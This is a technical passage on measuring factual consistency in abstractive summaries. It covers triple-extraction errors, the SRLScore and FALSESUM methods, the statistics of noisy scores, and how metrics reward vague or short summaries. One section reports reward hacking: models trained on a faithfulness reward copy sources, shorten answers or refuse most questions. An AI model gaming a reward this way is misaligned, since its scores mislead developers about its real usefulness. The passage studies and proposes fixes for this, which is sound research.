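*Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, by Zhu and colleagues, gives an example of such an error from a football report. Gareth Bale scored two goals and Cristiano Ronaldo scored five, but a neural model's summary credited Bale with five. Both the name and the number are in the article. A triple check would catch the error if the extractor produced (Bale, scored, five goals), but not if it dropped the number and produced (Bale, scored, goals).

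In the other example, the French prime minister announced that the authorities had foiled a terror plot. In the summary, Israel's prime minister said that the plot "has not been done". Zhu and colleagues ran a correction program they had trained on summaries with swapped names, and it changed Israel to France. The corrected sentence named the right speaker and would have passed a check of names and speakers, but its claim still didn't match the article.

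### What the remedies cost

Adding semantic roles to triples helps catch some of these errors. SRLScore, the metric from *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling*, has slots for negation, time and place, but none for conditions, causes or certainty. Its basic version takes about ten times as long as BARTScore, which needs no extraction.

Each extra slot also gives the extractor another chance to make a mistake. If it fills each slot correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three parts of a triple right 86% of the time, but all seven parts of a longer fact right only 70% of the time. Partial credit reduces the penalty for these mistakes, but it also reduces the penalty for real errors in the summary.

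A qualifier is a label attached to a triple, as in (council, sell, museum; certainty: possible). To represent conditions and causes, the graph needs links between whole facts. The extractor has to label "may", "could" and "is considering" consistently in both texts. The scoring rule also has to count a missing "may" or "if" as an error, and SRLScore's would not, because it skips empty slots.

A graph of the whole sentence, like those in FactGraph (Ribeiro et al.), keeps more of these words but takes longer to build. FactGraph parses each sentence separately, so if the cause is in one sentence and the effect is in the next, neither graph contains the causal link. Only the part of the system that processes the text directly could detect an error in that link.

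Another approach is to keep the claims as text. Agrawal, whose GraphEval+ uses triples, was also exploring short sentences with names in place of pronouns. But sentences that make sense by themselves have to repeat information from one another. *DnDScore* (2024), which tests ways of splitting a text into such claims, found that they overlapped more than claims not rewritten to stand alone, so a score could count the same fact several times.

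The simplest remedy is to give the full sentence to an entailment model alongside the triples. The model can then read the "if" and the "may", although its verdict won't show which part of the sentence is wrong. It also has to have learned from similar errors. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, created such training data in four steps:

1. Software extracts verbs and the phrases that go with them from an article and its reference summary.
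2. It blanks out some of these phrases in the summary.
3. A language model fills the blanks with wrong material, either from elsewhere in the article or invented.
4. The false summary becomes an example of a text that the article doesn't support.

In one case, "many of the children" replaced two judges who pleaded guilty to fraud charges. The researchers also trained the language model to insert wrong adjectives and adverbs, which plain triples often omit. Adding 100,000 of these examples to ordinary training data improved entailment models on four collections of summaries. But the method depends on open extraction, so facts that the extractor misses or garbles can weaken the training data.

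Full-sentence checks still make mistakes with negation. Ramprasad and Wallace found that two trained checkers, MiniCheck and UniEval, often lowered a summary's score when a harmless rewording added a "not". In one example, the original said an author was mistaken about the day of a test, and the rewording said the author did not realise the test was on another day.

### How extraction errors add up

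Even for errors that a triple check can catch in principle, the score may be too noisy to reveal them. Suppose a program turns each fact in a summary into a triple and gets a true fact right with probability 0.9. The source graph contains the same fact with probability 0.8, and the program recognises the match with probability 0.9. These figures are only illustrative, but the first is close to the 28 of 32 relations that were fully supported in the better half of the TRACE-KG audit. The chance that a true fact counts as supported is then

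0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

So a completely faithful summary scores 0.65 on average. If the summary has ten facts and one is false, the average falls to 9 × 0.648 ÷ 10, or 0.58. The difference is less than half the standard deviation of a faithful summary's score, which is

√(0.648 × 0.352 ÷ 10) = 0.15

A faithful summary will score higher than one with a false fact only about 62% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Failing every summary that has an unmatched fact would not help, because only 0.648¹⁰, or 1.3%, of faithful ten-fact summaries would pass.

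Average scores are more useful than single scores because averaging reduces random variation. Over 100 faithful summaries, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.015. Suppose one system is always faithful and another makes one false statement in every summary. About 80 summaries from each would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the second system makes a false statement in only one summary out of five, the same chance would require about 2,100 from each. A metric can therefore rank systems correctly even when its scores for single summaries are little better than guesses.

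The calculation assumes that the program succeeds or fails on each fact independently and that false facts never match. If one badly parsed sentence spoils several triples, scores will vary more. If false facts sometimes match, for instance because the extractor drops a "not", the difference between the averages will shrink.

It also assumes that the program works equally well on every system's summaries. If one system uses more of its own words, the chance of recognising a match might fall from 0.9 to 0.8. Its faithful summaries would then average 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.58, the same as summaries that copy the source's wording but get one fact in ten wrong. This bias favours systems that copy, and scoring more summaries doesn't remove it.

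### How to get a high score without a good summary

A score that measures only the share of supported facts also rewards writing less. Suppose the reference summary of the museum article is "The city museum in Port Ellery reopened on Tuesday. Its director, Ida Holm, thanked Per Dahl." This summary contains four triples. The table gives the scores of four possible summaries, assuming perfect extraction.

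| Summary | Triples found in source | Reference triples covered | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article's first sentence, copied | 4/4 | 2/4 | 0.56 |
| The museum reopened on Tuesday. | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.31 |
| The museum underwent repairs. | 1/1 | 0/4 | 0.13 |
| The city museum in Port Ellery reopened on Tuesday. Its director, Ida Holm, thanked the mayor. | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.88 |

The first three summaries rightly get full marks for faithfulness because everything in them is true to the source, even though one leaves out all the news. Anyone choosing a summariser by this score alone would pick one that says very little. The third summary also contains no names, dates or numbers, and some entity checks automatically give such a summary 100%.

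Repetition also raises the score, because restating a true fact in different words increases the share of supported facts, just as adding a copied sentence does. *Core* (2024) identifies two tricks that raise such scores, which are making vague claims that are almost bound to be true and repeating the safest claims. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and different from one another. When *DnDScore* applied a similar filter for duplicates to ordinary generated text, factuality scores changed by no more than two percentage points in most cases and by almost four in one. Repetition therefore seems to have little effect on scores unless someone uses it deliberately to raise them.

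Ramprasad and Wallace also replaced summaries with the fragment "the document discusses". Scores from SummaC and three trained checkers rose by more than 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the language-model judge's scores barely changed. A graph-based metric might find no complete triple in the fragment, so its score would depend on how its developers treated an empty graph.

### What happens when models train on faithfulness

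Developers may produce such behaviour without intending to, by using a faithfulness score as a training reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* shows why this favours copying, using models that write long answers from retrieved passages. Let s<sub>c</sub> be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, s<sub>a</sub> the same share for sentences the model writes itself, and ρ the share of sentences it copies. The reward is

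R = s<sub>a</sub> + ρ(s<sub>c</sub> − s<sub>a</sub>)

In one collection, people marked 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others as unsupported. At those rates, a model rewarded for its share of supported sentences would score 0.92 if it copied 40% of its sentences. It could raise this to 0.98 by copying everything, without getting better at writing true sentences of its own.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on this kind of reward and then tried two common safeguards. A sentence is "empty" if a checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

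| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

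Every version scored higher for faithfulness than the untrained model but was less useful. With the reward alone, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then refused most questions.

The paper's solution rewards each sentence separately instead of the whole answer, and gives credit only if the sentence is supported, isn't mostly copied and isn't empty. Across four models and five collections, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. However, a close paraphrase still counts as original writing, and the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain an answer.

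These were answers to questions, and the results for summaries are less dramatic. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) first trained a T5 model to summarise BBC articles in the ordinary way. It then rewarded the model for summaries that an entailment model considered supported, with either a weaker or a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. Three people rated each summary of 100 articles.

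| Measure | Ordinary training | Reward, weaker penalty | Reward, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, by the entailment model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported, by human raters | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Covers the important points, by human raters | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

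The summaries became shorter and closer to the article's wording, but people also found them more faithful and better at covering the important points. The entailment model rated 94.7% of the summaries as supported, while only 56.6% of the human ratings were "supported". A developer who tested the summarizer with the same entailment model that served as its reward would therefore have greatly overestimated its faithfulness.

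Some gains in faithfulness don't come from copying. On XSum, Zhu and colleagues found that their graph-based summariser used more new phrases than two competing systems, although one of those, UniLM, scored higher for faithfulness. Still, *FEQA* (2020) found that errors become more common as models reword more, so any method that makes a model copy more will tend to look like an improvement. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues therefore compared systems with a control that copied just as much, and several methods meant to improve faithfulness did not consistently beat it. They then trained a program to choose, for each document, a summary that was both faithful and written in new words. It did better than the control, which shows that the trade-off between faithfulness and rewording can be improved.

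Using several metrics at once may also make a reward harder to exploit. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained models on pairs of similarly worded summaries and left out pairs on which the metrics strongly disagreed. Faithfulness improved in both older models and recent large ones. Because the summaries in each pair are worded similarly, a model should be less likely to learn that copying is rewarded, but if all the metrics favour copying, combining them would not remove that bias.

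### Pairing faithfulness with coverage

An evaluation needs a second score for what the summary leaves out, based on a standard of importance such as the facts in a reference summary or a list of key points that people have chosen. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend giving more weight to a source's central content, which would also make it harder to raise a score with filler.

Averaging the faithfulness and coverage scores can hide a false statement. In the museum example, the copied sentence scores 1.00 for faithfulness and 0.50 for coverage, and the summary with the invented thanks to the mayor scores 0.75 for both, so their averages are equal. It would be safer to set a minimum faithfulness score and compare coverage only among the systems that meet it.

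ROUGE can give a quick estimate of coverage, which is close to what Lin designed it to do. Recall suits this better than F1, but longer summaries tend to have higher recall, so the systems should write summaries of the same length. ROUGE can't replace a faithfulness check, because the summary with the invented thanks has the highest recall in the museum table, at 0.88.

A sharp drop in ROUGE can mean that a model has started to write very little, but a smaller drop may be harmless. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points while human ratings for covering the important points rose by 16 percentage points. A model that stops imitating the unsupported details in the BBC references will match fewer of their words, so someone should read a sample of its summaries before judging it worse for its lower ROUGE score.
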